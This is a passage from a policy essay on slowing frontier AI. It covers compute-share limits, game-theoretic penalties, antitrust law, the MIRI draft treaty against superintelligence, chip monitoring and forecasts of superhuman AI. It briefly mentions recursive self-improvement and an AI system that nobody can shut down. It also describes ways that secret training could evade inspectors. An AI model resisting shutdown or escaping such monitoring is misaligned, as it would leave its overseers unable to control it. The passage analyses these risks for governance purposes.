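Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). By November, Anthropic had started working with them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for a law that included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considered an outright pause neither feasible nor desirable.

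The federal government has been less enthusiastic about a slowdown. ABC News listed pushback from President Trump among the obstacles, and none of the four layers of control in the White House accord of 29 September limits the speed of development. But the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

None of these steps amounts to the jointly negotiated framework that the lawmakers requested. Google released four models in seven weeks that autumn, but this does not prove that the companies were insincere, because Amodei's version of pacing allows training and technical progress to continue. Without an agreed measure of speed, outsiders cannot tell whether any company has slowed down.

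### What a speed limit could limit

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes several measures that the US government could impose on American companies. The simplest is a temporary halt to improving frontier models. Companies would keep earning revenue but would have to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training.

A milder rule would divide a company's computing power, for example by requiring at least 70% to go to serving customers and 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving its models. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since much work is both. The company would therefore have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%, so that anything it learned about building stronger models would help its competitors too.

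Another option targets recursive self-improvement by allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a related rule, under which the leading laboratory could not use its best model for frontier AI research but everyone else could. He argued that this would by definition stop the frontier from advancing, but it might still advance if the second-placed laboratory used the leader's model to overtake it. Howard's post was partly a challenge to Anthropic, and he does not favour slowing AI down.

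The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk instead of speed. Several independent assessors would estimate the risk from each company's continuing work, which would have to stay below a maximum, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. Even at that limit, if three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 17 months, and the risks were independent, the total chance of catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99^51, or about 40%. The group accepts roughly this level of risk to stay ahead of China, having assumed a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A risk limit would reward safer designs as well as slower work, but it would depend on contestable judgements that companies or a hostile government could influence. Computing shares are a cruder measure, but auditors could check them more easily.

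### Two laboratories and a penalty

Two laboratories can face the same choice as the two rival states in the earlier example, where racing alone was worth 4. The table gives A's result first:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing is worth one point more whatever the other laboratory does, so both race and get 1 each although they could have had 3.

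Now suppose the laboratories sign an agreement under which an auditor has probability p of catching a laboratory that races, which then loses F points as a penalty. Racing still gains one point but loses p × F points on average, so a laboratory does better by keeping the agreement when p × F exceeds 1. If the auditor catches half of all violations, the penalty must exceed 2 points. If it catches one in ten, the penalty must exceed 10 points, far more than the laboratory could gain by racing alone.

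Existing fines would probably be too small. The AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. If one point were worth €2 billion to that company, the fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. Deterring the laboratories would require larger penalties or the threat of losing something else, such as access to chips.

The model omits several things that make agreement harder:

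- Auditors make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse an honest laboratory with probability f, the condition becomes (p − f) × F > 1. With p at 50% and f at 10%, the penalty must exceed 2.5 points instead of 2.
- There are more than two laboratories. If five sign and each has an independent 90% chance of complying, all five comply only 59% of the time.
- The laboratories are not equal. One that is far behind has less to lose from breaking the agreement and more to gain from a rival's pause.

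The model also omits later rounds, which can make agreement easier. Suppose the laboratories face the same choice every year, and each will race forever once the other has cheated. A laboratory that cheats gets 4 this year and 1 in every later year, instead of 3 every year. Each laboratory then does better by cooperating, even without a fine, if it values next year's result at more than a third of this year's. But a laboratory that expects recursive self-improvement to settle the race within a year has little reason to consider later rounds.

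The table doesn't include payoffs for the public. Two laboratories might each get 3 because the world is safer, or because they spend less on research and charge customers more.

### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law exists partly to prevent competitors from profiting in this way. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they normally condemn a pact among competitors to limit output without hearing a justification. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause has the form of such a pact. The features that would make it work, such as firm commitments, notification and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove that the agreement exists.

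A safety defence might fail even if a court agreed to hear it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, calling the argument an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Judges might be more lenient towards AI companies because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by state attorneys general, which a friendly federal government cannot block.

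Congress could remove most of the antitrust problem by requiring the pause itself, because companies would then be obeying a statute rather than conspiring. An earlier article in Lawfare suggests narrower measures. Congress could protect safety cooperation as it already protects the sharing of information about cyberattacks, or the antitrust agencies could promise in published guidance to weigh the benefits of genuine safety research. Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption because companies could use it to hide ordinary collusion.

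Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. That is true of measures a company can adopt alone, such as giving outside evaluators access. But an agreement among companies to limit the speed of development could raise antitrust problems, and a body like the one Hassabis proposed could coordinate such a limit with less legal risk if Congress gave it the authority.

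### Rivals outside the agreement

The economist Christian Catalini doubted that China would hold back while American laboratories slowed down, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Alaga and Schuett had addressed the same objection in 2023, arguing that American pauses would be short, that export controls kept the best chips from Chinese companies, and that those companies had less incentive to build frontier language models. The last argument is weaker now that Chinese developers have built models close to the frontier.

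Amodei concedes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, which may be small. Suppose American laboratories are six months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese ones continue at full speed. The Chinese laboratories catch up after 12 months, in which the Americans have done six months' work. If the Americans slow only to 90%, they keep their lead for 60 months and do 54 months' work. In both cases they gain six months for safety. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but under these assumptions, gaining that much time would require either a larger lead or China's cooperation.

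The AI Futures Project has a better reply, which is that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal. If Chinese developers slowed to 75% of their current speed while the Americans worked at half speed, they would need 24 months to catch up, and the Americans would gain 12 months instead of six. Nobody knows how large the effect would be. An agreement with China would be more reliable, provided each side could check the other's compliance.

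### A jump after the pause

Chips and training methods would keep improving during a pause in large training runs. Suppose training efficiency triples in a year and a laboratory's stock of chips doubles. After a one-year pause, the laboratory's next training run could be effectively six times as large as its last. Without the pause, it would probably have reached that scale in several smaller steps, with a chance to notice new dangers at each.

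Alaga and Schuett therefore want a pause to slow research as well as releases. Limiting how much training runs can grow after the pause would also help. If each run could be at most twice the effective size of the last one that passed its tests, a sixfold increase would take three runs. The AI Futures Project's halt would use the chips to serve customers, but companies could still stockpile training data, and human researchers could still find more efficient methods. The risk of a jump when training resumes is therefore a strong objection to a pause with a fixed end date and no plan for restarting, but a weaker one to a gradual slowdown.

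### Delayed benefits

Slowing AI could also delay cures and lead to more deaths. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in about 6 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of AI killing all 8 billion of them by more than 0.075 percentage points.

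People who take human extinction seriously will find that condition easy to meet, but those who consider it science fiction will find the loss unacceptable. The figure probably overstates the loss, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing models during a slowdown. Medical trials and drug approval also take years, and slower frontier AI development would not necessarily delay them. A long or badly designed pause would do much more harm.

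### "They could just stop"

The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky responded to *Pacing the Frontier* by saying, "It is their company. They could just stop." David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposals would look like an attempt at regulatory capture.

Anthropic argues that a laboratory that stops alone only changes who is in the lead, and may hand it to someone less careful. In the two-laboratory example, the one that slows alone gets nothing, but real laboratories have choices between racing and stopping. OpenAI paused its own training after the July break-in, and Anthropic admitted evaluators without waiting for its rivals. A company several months ahead could give up some of that lead and still be first. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the statement but added that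 he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

Other critics doubt that the industry should set the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed for its public offering days before its June call. The timing is weak evidence of a motive, since promising to halt work on its main product under some conditions is an odd way for a company to attract investors. But a limit that slowed every company equally would preserve the leader's advantage, whatever its motives. It would be much harder to accuse the leader of protecting its position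 if it accepted a stricter limit than the companies behind it.

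## Proposals for a treaty against superintelligence

Most supporters of pacing want slower AI development or the option of a temporary pause. Others want a treaty that forbids the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It contains fifteen articles with commentary. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), anyone who builds superhuman AI with present methods will most likely cause a catastrophe. If that is right, a single violation anywhere could be fatal, so the treaty would have to restrain even countries that refuse to sign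 it.

### The MIRI draft

The draft's limits depend on how much computation a training run uses:

- **Below 10^22 FLOP:** anyone may train a model without permission.
- **From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP:** the developer must hand over its code and data for review, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- **Above 10^24 FLOP:** training is banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles.

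The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would cap training at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the AI Act's threshold and a hundredth of California's. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used about three times that much computation. People could keep using existing models, but developers could add no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. Scher and colleagues would rather limit dangerous abilities directly, but they limit computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

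Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared site open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would update the register every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters would keep their chips too, but might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

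Limits on computation would fail if researchers kept finding ways to train models with less of it. The draft therefore bans research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on faster AI chips. It also bans funding, teaching or publishing such research, but allows work on specific applications such as drug discovery. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough that officials could track many of them.

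An Executive Council made up of the United States and China would govern the MIRI agreement. The council could admit other countries, and each member would have a veto. A technical body would set the detailed rules. In an emergency, its director-general could change the training limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. By comparison, adjusting the Montreal Protocol takes months. However, all of the Protocol's members can vote on adjustments, whereas only the council could amend the MIRI agreement.

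Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. If any country, member or not, seemed to be building superintelligence, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, take "Protective Actions". These could include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

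The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once several conditions hold, which they think could take decades. Researchers would need a record of solving alignment problems over several years, and experts would have to agree that the methods work. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop the technology. Scher and colleagues leave the details open. Because the council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the ban in force indefinitely.

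### *A Narrow Path* and the Statement on Superintelligence

The campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. Its plan has three phases:

- **Phase 0, Safety:** countries pass laws and create institutions that should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years.
- **Phase 1, Stability:** international institutions keep those controls from collapsing because of rivalry between states or a rogue developer.
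- **Phase 2, Flourishing:** people use a better science of intelligence to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

MIRI's plan depends on the US and Chinese governments, whereas ControlAI wants countries to start legislating immediately. A country could therefore begin ControlAI's Phase 0 alone, though its companies would fall behind until others followed. ControlAI says in *The Direct Institutional Plan* that it has drafted bills for Britain and the United States. Its 20-year period gives companies and researchers a date to plan around, but alignment may take more or less time than that. MIRI sets conditions instead, which avoids this problem but leaves two governments to judge when they have been met.

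The Future of Life Institute, which also organised the 2023 pause letter, published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories at the launch, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported over 50,000. The signatories include Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026).

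Such a broad group could sign partly because the statement does not mention chips, inspectors or enforcement. Their signatures therefore show support for the aim, but not for air strikes on data centres. The statement would also require public consent before anyone lifted the ban, a requirement that MIRI's suggested conditions do not include.

### Finding the chips and checking their use

Inspectors would start by comparing sales records with what chip owners declared, which is feasible because a few companies design and make most AI chips. This would reveal a company that bought 5,000 chips and registered 3,000, but it would miss smuggled chips and any that a government made secretly. Sales records already exist, yet Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even a 1% error in the records could leave 100,000 chips missing if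 the world had computing power equal to 10 million H100s.

Next, inspectors would visit the sites. Satellites can spot a data centre with more than 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment, substations and heat, and a visitor can immediately confirm what it is. Both methods work now if governments allow the visits, but they are much less useful for small clusters. Sixteen H100s, at about 700 watts each, use about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric car charger. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether officials could find clusters of 1,000 chips, and think detection may become quite difficult below 100.

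Even after counting the chips, inspectors do not know what the chips are computing. Power meters measure how hard chips are working, and network monitors measure how much data passes between them. Conventional training needs far faster connections than running a finished model, so inspectors could install cables that are fast enough for using a model but too slow for training one. But engineers have learned to train models with less communication between chips. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents connected over the internet. That took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, six times the level at which MIRI's approval rule begins. Some newer training methods also consist largely of having a model generate answers, which looks much like ordinary use. Meters and network monitors are available today, but nobody has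 shown that they can reliably detect training that a government is trying to hide.

Monitoring could also be built into the chips. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would repeat short sections to check that the record matched the snapshots. Other features could report a chip's location or shut it down unless it received regular permission. These features would help against smugglers and private companies, but a government with physical control of the chips might disable them. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that features robust enough for use between rival states would take two to five years to develop. Scher and colleagues saw little progress in the following year and would rely on on-site inspectors until the technology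 matures. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

Whistleblowers could reveal secret research and deliberate deception, which sensors may miss. The draft would give them anonymous reporting channels, void any contract that silenced them, and offer them and their families asylum. People can report violations today, but few have this protection. No one can predict whether a whistleblower will come forward, and a small, loyal team may never produce one. The West learned the scale of the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme only after the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989, 14 years after the treaty banning such weapons took effect.

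Several imperfect methods of detecting violations can work well together. In the earlier example of two rival states, a government that valued racing alone at 100 would keep the agreement only if inspectors had about a 98% chance of catching it cheating. Five independent methods that each caught a cheat 55% of the time would be enough, since 1 − 0.45^5 is just over 98%. But a government good at hiding a project would probably defeat several methods at once. Mauricio Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that states could eventually use six largely independent approaches, though most of the technology still had to be built or tested against deliberate attacks.

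### How quickly a hidden cluster could break the limit

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 doing low-precision arithmetic at half its peak speed performs about 10^15 FLOP a second. The time a cluster needs to reach the training limit is then:

time in seconds = 10^24 ÷ (number of chips × 10^15)

A cluster of 1,000 chips would need a million seconds, or about 12 days. The table compares these times with the authors' schedule for registering clusters of each size.

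| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Planned registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | about 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | about 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | about 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | about 2 years | year 2 |

The schedule leaves little room for mistakes, because if officials found a 1,000-chip cluster three days late, its owner could already have finished a banned training run. Such a run would still fall far short of building a superintelligence. The same cluster would need more than three years to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly to leave this margin.

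Better algorithms would eliminate the margin. The paper cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The next table tracks a model that would need 10^24 FLOP to train when the agreement begins. The last column shows how far the 16-chip limit would have to fall for an unregistered cluster to still take two years to train it.

| Years later | FLOP needed | Time on 16 chips | Chips allowed |
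|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 731 days | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 244 days | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | 0.2 |

After four years, the rule would have to cover roughly the power of one high-end gaming graphics card. Scher and colleagues accept that inspecting home computers would be wrong and might not be possible, which is why they want to restrict research. If the research ban cut yearly efficiency gains from a factor of three to 20%, a hundredfold gain would take about 25 years instead of just over four. How long the treaty lasts therefore depends on the research ban, which is the hardest part to check because a few people with ordinary computers may be able to develop a new algorithm.

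The figures are also going out of date. Scher and colleagues based their ceiling on the algorithms of mid-2025. At the rate of algorithmic improvement they use, the equivalent limit in December 2026 would be about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP. They also assumed that people could safely keep using existing models because, in August 2025, these did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. By June 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. If existing models can help a secret project find better algorithms, inspectors would need to monitor how people use AI as well as how companies train it. Scher and colleagues warn that this would be more invasive and might be impossible.

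### Power and secrecy

Under the draft, an Indian university would generally need permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector to train a medium-sized model. India would have no vote on the rules unless the council admitted it. Foreign officials could question scientists about their work, and governments would gain a reason to watch people who had committed no crime. A government could easily use a register of chips and researchers against political opponents.

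Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They also argue that narrow powers, transparency and shared control could limit abuse. The comparison is persuasive to people who expect companies to build superintelligence soon. Those who doubt this would compare the treaty with ordinary regulation, which gives governments far less power. The draft contains few of the safeguards that would reassure them.

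Secret government projects are a harder problem. MIRI's draft allows "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites only if the whole council agrees, so China and the United States could each veto an inspection on their own territory. The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its version is much weaker where the two countries are most likely to distrust each other. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

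Both governments would still have their own spies, satellites and whistleblowers, and the draft gives them all the information the technical body collects. This might be enough to find a large data centre. If one government suspected a small laboratory and the other refused a visit, the first could accept the risk, leave the agreement or attack.

### The risk of war

Countries that never signed would face the same threat of attack. The draft treats pre-emptive strikes as self-defence under the UN Charter, but most international lawyers accept self-defence only against an armed attack that has begun or is imminent. Members would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression. If Russia stayed out, it would not have made that promise, and it has nuclear weapons. Even a small chance of nuclear war could outweigh the benefit of destroying one data centre.

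The authors present force as a last resort. The attacking country would have to target only AI facilities, explain its purpose publicly and stop once the danger had passed. The authors argue that openly threatening force makes its use less likely. Abecassis, one of the four authors, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

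This reply works best when everyone sees the same threat and the intelligence is right. The draft cites the 1998 bombing of Iraq as a precedent, but five years later the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. An AI project could be even easier to misjudge, since the same chips can train a banned model or run a legal one. The council would review each attack only afterwards, and the United States and China could each veto any finding against itself.

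### The benefits a ban would delay

Under the previous section's assumption that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the world's 60 million yearly deaths, a 20-year ban would result in 120 million more deaths. If only people alive today are counted, the ban would have to lower the chance of human extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. It would also cost AI companies and their investors a great deal of money, and the United States would lose its technological lead.

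Scher and colleagues accept these losses because they think the risk is far above 1.5%. They would also keep some of the benefits by leaving current models in use and allowing specialised AI for medicine and industry. If those tools delivered half the medical gains, the required reduction in risk would fall to 0.75 percentage points. But nobody knows how much specialised systems could achieve without further progress in general-purpose AI.

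The calculation also assumes that the ban removes some of the danger. If people built superintelligence 20 years later but understood it no better, they would only have postponed the danger. Alignment researchers would have to make progress with existing models and the smaller ones that the limits allow. Amodei has argued that early models were too weak for researchers to learn from them how to make later ones safe, and today's models might have the same limitation. The years-long record of success that the proposal requires would therefore be hard to interpret, because a method that works on a 2026 model might fail on a much more capable one.

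### If superintelligence is distant or safe

Many experts doubt that superintelligence is near or that it would be dangerous. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at everything, and the rest gave a lower chance. These answers are weak evidence for either side because such an event has no precedent. A government that put the chance of disaster at 0.1% could reject the ban because it expected the ban to do more harm than good.

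Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10% risk of extinction is unacceptable, and that governments demand strict precautions against far smaller dangers, such as nuclear accidents. They add that a halt would give people time to deal with unemployment and the misuse of AI. These are good arguments for precautions, but a country worried mainly about jobs would have little reason to accept foreign inspectors or the bombing of data centres.

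Proponents of a treaty argue against the compromise of waiting until the danger is clearer. They say that nobody can reliably tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous model, and that chips will be harder to find once more countries own them. Their argument supports preparing early, for example by registering chips and developing inspection methods, which would be useful even to governments that never accepted a ban. *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatories, calls for similar tools without requiring anyone to support a ban.

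### Support and opposition in late 2026

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, is delivering signatures to lawmakers for a campaign called Team Human. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, introduced it in October as a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* calls for the United States and China to slow down together, track AI chips and create a watchdog like the IAEA. It also supports the call for a ban on superintelligence. Online creators with a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers back the campaign, including the science presenter Mark Rober. Many people subscribe to several of these channels, and subscribers do not necessarily support a treaty. The campaign also cites a poll by Data for Progress, a left-leaning research group, in which 68% of voters backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.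 Support might fall if pollsters mentioned Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

President Trump opposes a slowdown. On 26 September he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also said he would rather not combine American AI efforts with China's, because the United States was well ahead. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) describes Congress as divided and thinks global cooperation is unlikely before a major incident.

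Xi Jinping has sounded more willing to cooperate. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules. But Xi did not endorse a ban, and China has not offered to admit American inspectors. New American limits on chip exports have also strained relations, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

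The United States and China have still agreed on some small steps. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September they agreed to create the hotline for AI incidents and start a regular dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on basic safety measures but gives no details.

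Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route to the treaty that begins with joint declarations and secure communication, and these steps resemble its first stages. Later in the second stage, each government would give advance notice of very large training runs and send the other a confidential yearly report on its most consequential AI systems, including the location and capacity of its data centres. Neither government has announced that it will do this.

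## What could be in place by 2050

A treaty that takes 17 years to build would be far too late if superhuman AI arrives in 2028, but in good time if it arrives in 2050. Current forecasts span that whole range, so governments have to choose which institutions to build without knowing how long they have.

### When forecasters expect superhuman AI

One of the shortest timelines comes from the AI Futures Project. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so good at AI research that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

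Their main new evidence was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), this figure could range from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about how difficult the test questions were. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated several trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods rely on recent data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

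Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely confirmed METR's findings at first but later changed his mind about what they imply. He argues that faster AI research is no evidence that AI will soon surpass experts in fields where data is harder to collect. Anthropic may also have sped up by giving its researchers more computing power for experiments, which METR did not rule out. He thinks the gains that staff report look too large. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, they said they would give up about 40% of their colleagues. That comparison may exaggerate the gap, because OpenAI asked about going back to an older model, not about having no model.

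Sentinel, a forecasting group, also moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026) in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

Larger groups expect slower change. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed a panel of specialists in April and May about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all desk work for at most five times the cost. *Shrinking AGI timelines* (80,000 Hours) reports the average of nearly 2,000 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents.

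| Forecast | Date of forecast | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | probably 2027 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | superhuman AI | about 2028 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI, by a four-part definition | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | spring 2026 | AGI, as judged by most of the panel | roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 |
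| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |

The last three predate METR's report. The researchers' answers also depended heavily on wording. Grace and colleagues got a 50% date of 2047 from one question and 2116 from a nearly equivalent one, which asked when machines could take over every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

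In recent years, AI has mostly progressed faster than forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on political questions) and the public underestimated AI most. Experts did better but still underestimated it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030, but a model reached that score soon after the survey closed.

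The AI Futures Project has made the opposite mistake. Its best-known scenario, published in 2025, had AI automating its own research in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later revised to 75%. The group also revises its dates quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their timelines had barely changed and that they were somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, they moved them much earlier. A government would be unwise to plan around any one of these dates.

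### The latest start date

Lead times turn a forecast into a deadline:

latest start date = arrival date − lead time

The next table applies this to arrival in January of 2028, 2035 or 2050. Just over 16 years passed between Eisenhower's speech and the main duty to accept nuclear inspections, rounded up here to 17.

| If it takes as long as | Lead time | For 2028 | For 2035 | For 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
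| China's generative AI rule | 4 months | September 2027 | September 2034 | September 2049 |
| California's frontier AI law | 23 months | February 2026 | February 2033 | February 2048 |
| the EU's model rules | 38 months | November 2024 | November 2031 | November 2046 |
| the Montreal Protocol | 6 years | January 2022 | January 2029 | January 2044 |
| the EU's stand-alone high-risk rules | 79 months | June 2021 | June 2028 | June 2043 |
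| nuclear inspections | 17 years | January 2011 | January 2018 | January 2033 |

In December 2026, only the Chinese rule's pace is still fast enough for 2028. For 2035, everything but nuclear inspections is still possible.

An institution that misses a forecast arrival date could still be useful, because nobody knows the actual date. If governments proposed a treaty in January 2027 and took six years over it, the first duties would begin in January 2033. The treaty would have about an even chance of being in time on the Metaculus forecast, and a chance above 80% on the expert panel's. An institution that took 17 years to set up would be ready in 2044, which would probably be in time on the panel's forecast but probably too late on the Metaculus one.

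These dates are also optimistic, because lead times are measured only to the first enforceable duty, and a new body still has to hire people and learn its job after that.

### How far to trust the lead times

Crises can shorten lead times. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments took five months to agree on a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents, and it took effect a month later. They could work from guidelines the IAEA had published the year before. But the convention only required states to share information. A broader convention on the safety of nuclear power plants didn't take effect until October 1996, more than ten years after the accident, and it created no inspectors or penalties. An AI incident could similarly lead governments to agree within months on a duty to report incidents, especially if somebody had already drafted it, without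 creating an inspectorate.

Some delays in regulating AI come from disagreement, and others come from work that takes time even when people agree, such as training inspectors. A crisis mainly shortens the first kind of delay. Agreement may also come too late to help if the crisis is an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can shut down.

The past cases are poor predictors for other reasons too. The Montreal Protocol and the nuclear inspection system are famous because they succeeded, and proposals that failed have no lead time to measure. The nuclear figure also depends on the starting date, and would be seven years longer if counted from the American plan of 1946 instead of Eisenhower's speech. With only two cases, even if a future AI treaty's lead time followed the same distribution as theirs, it would have a one-in-three chance of taking longer than both and the same chance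 of being quicker than both.

### Superhuman AI before 2030

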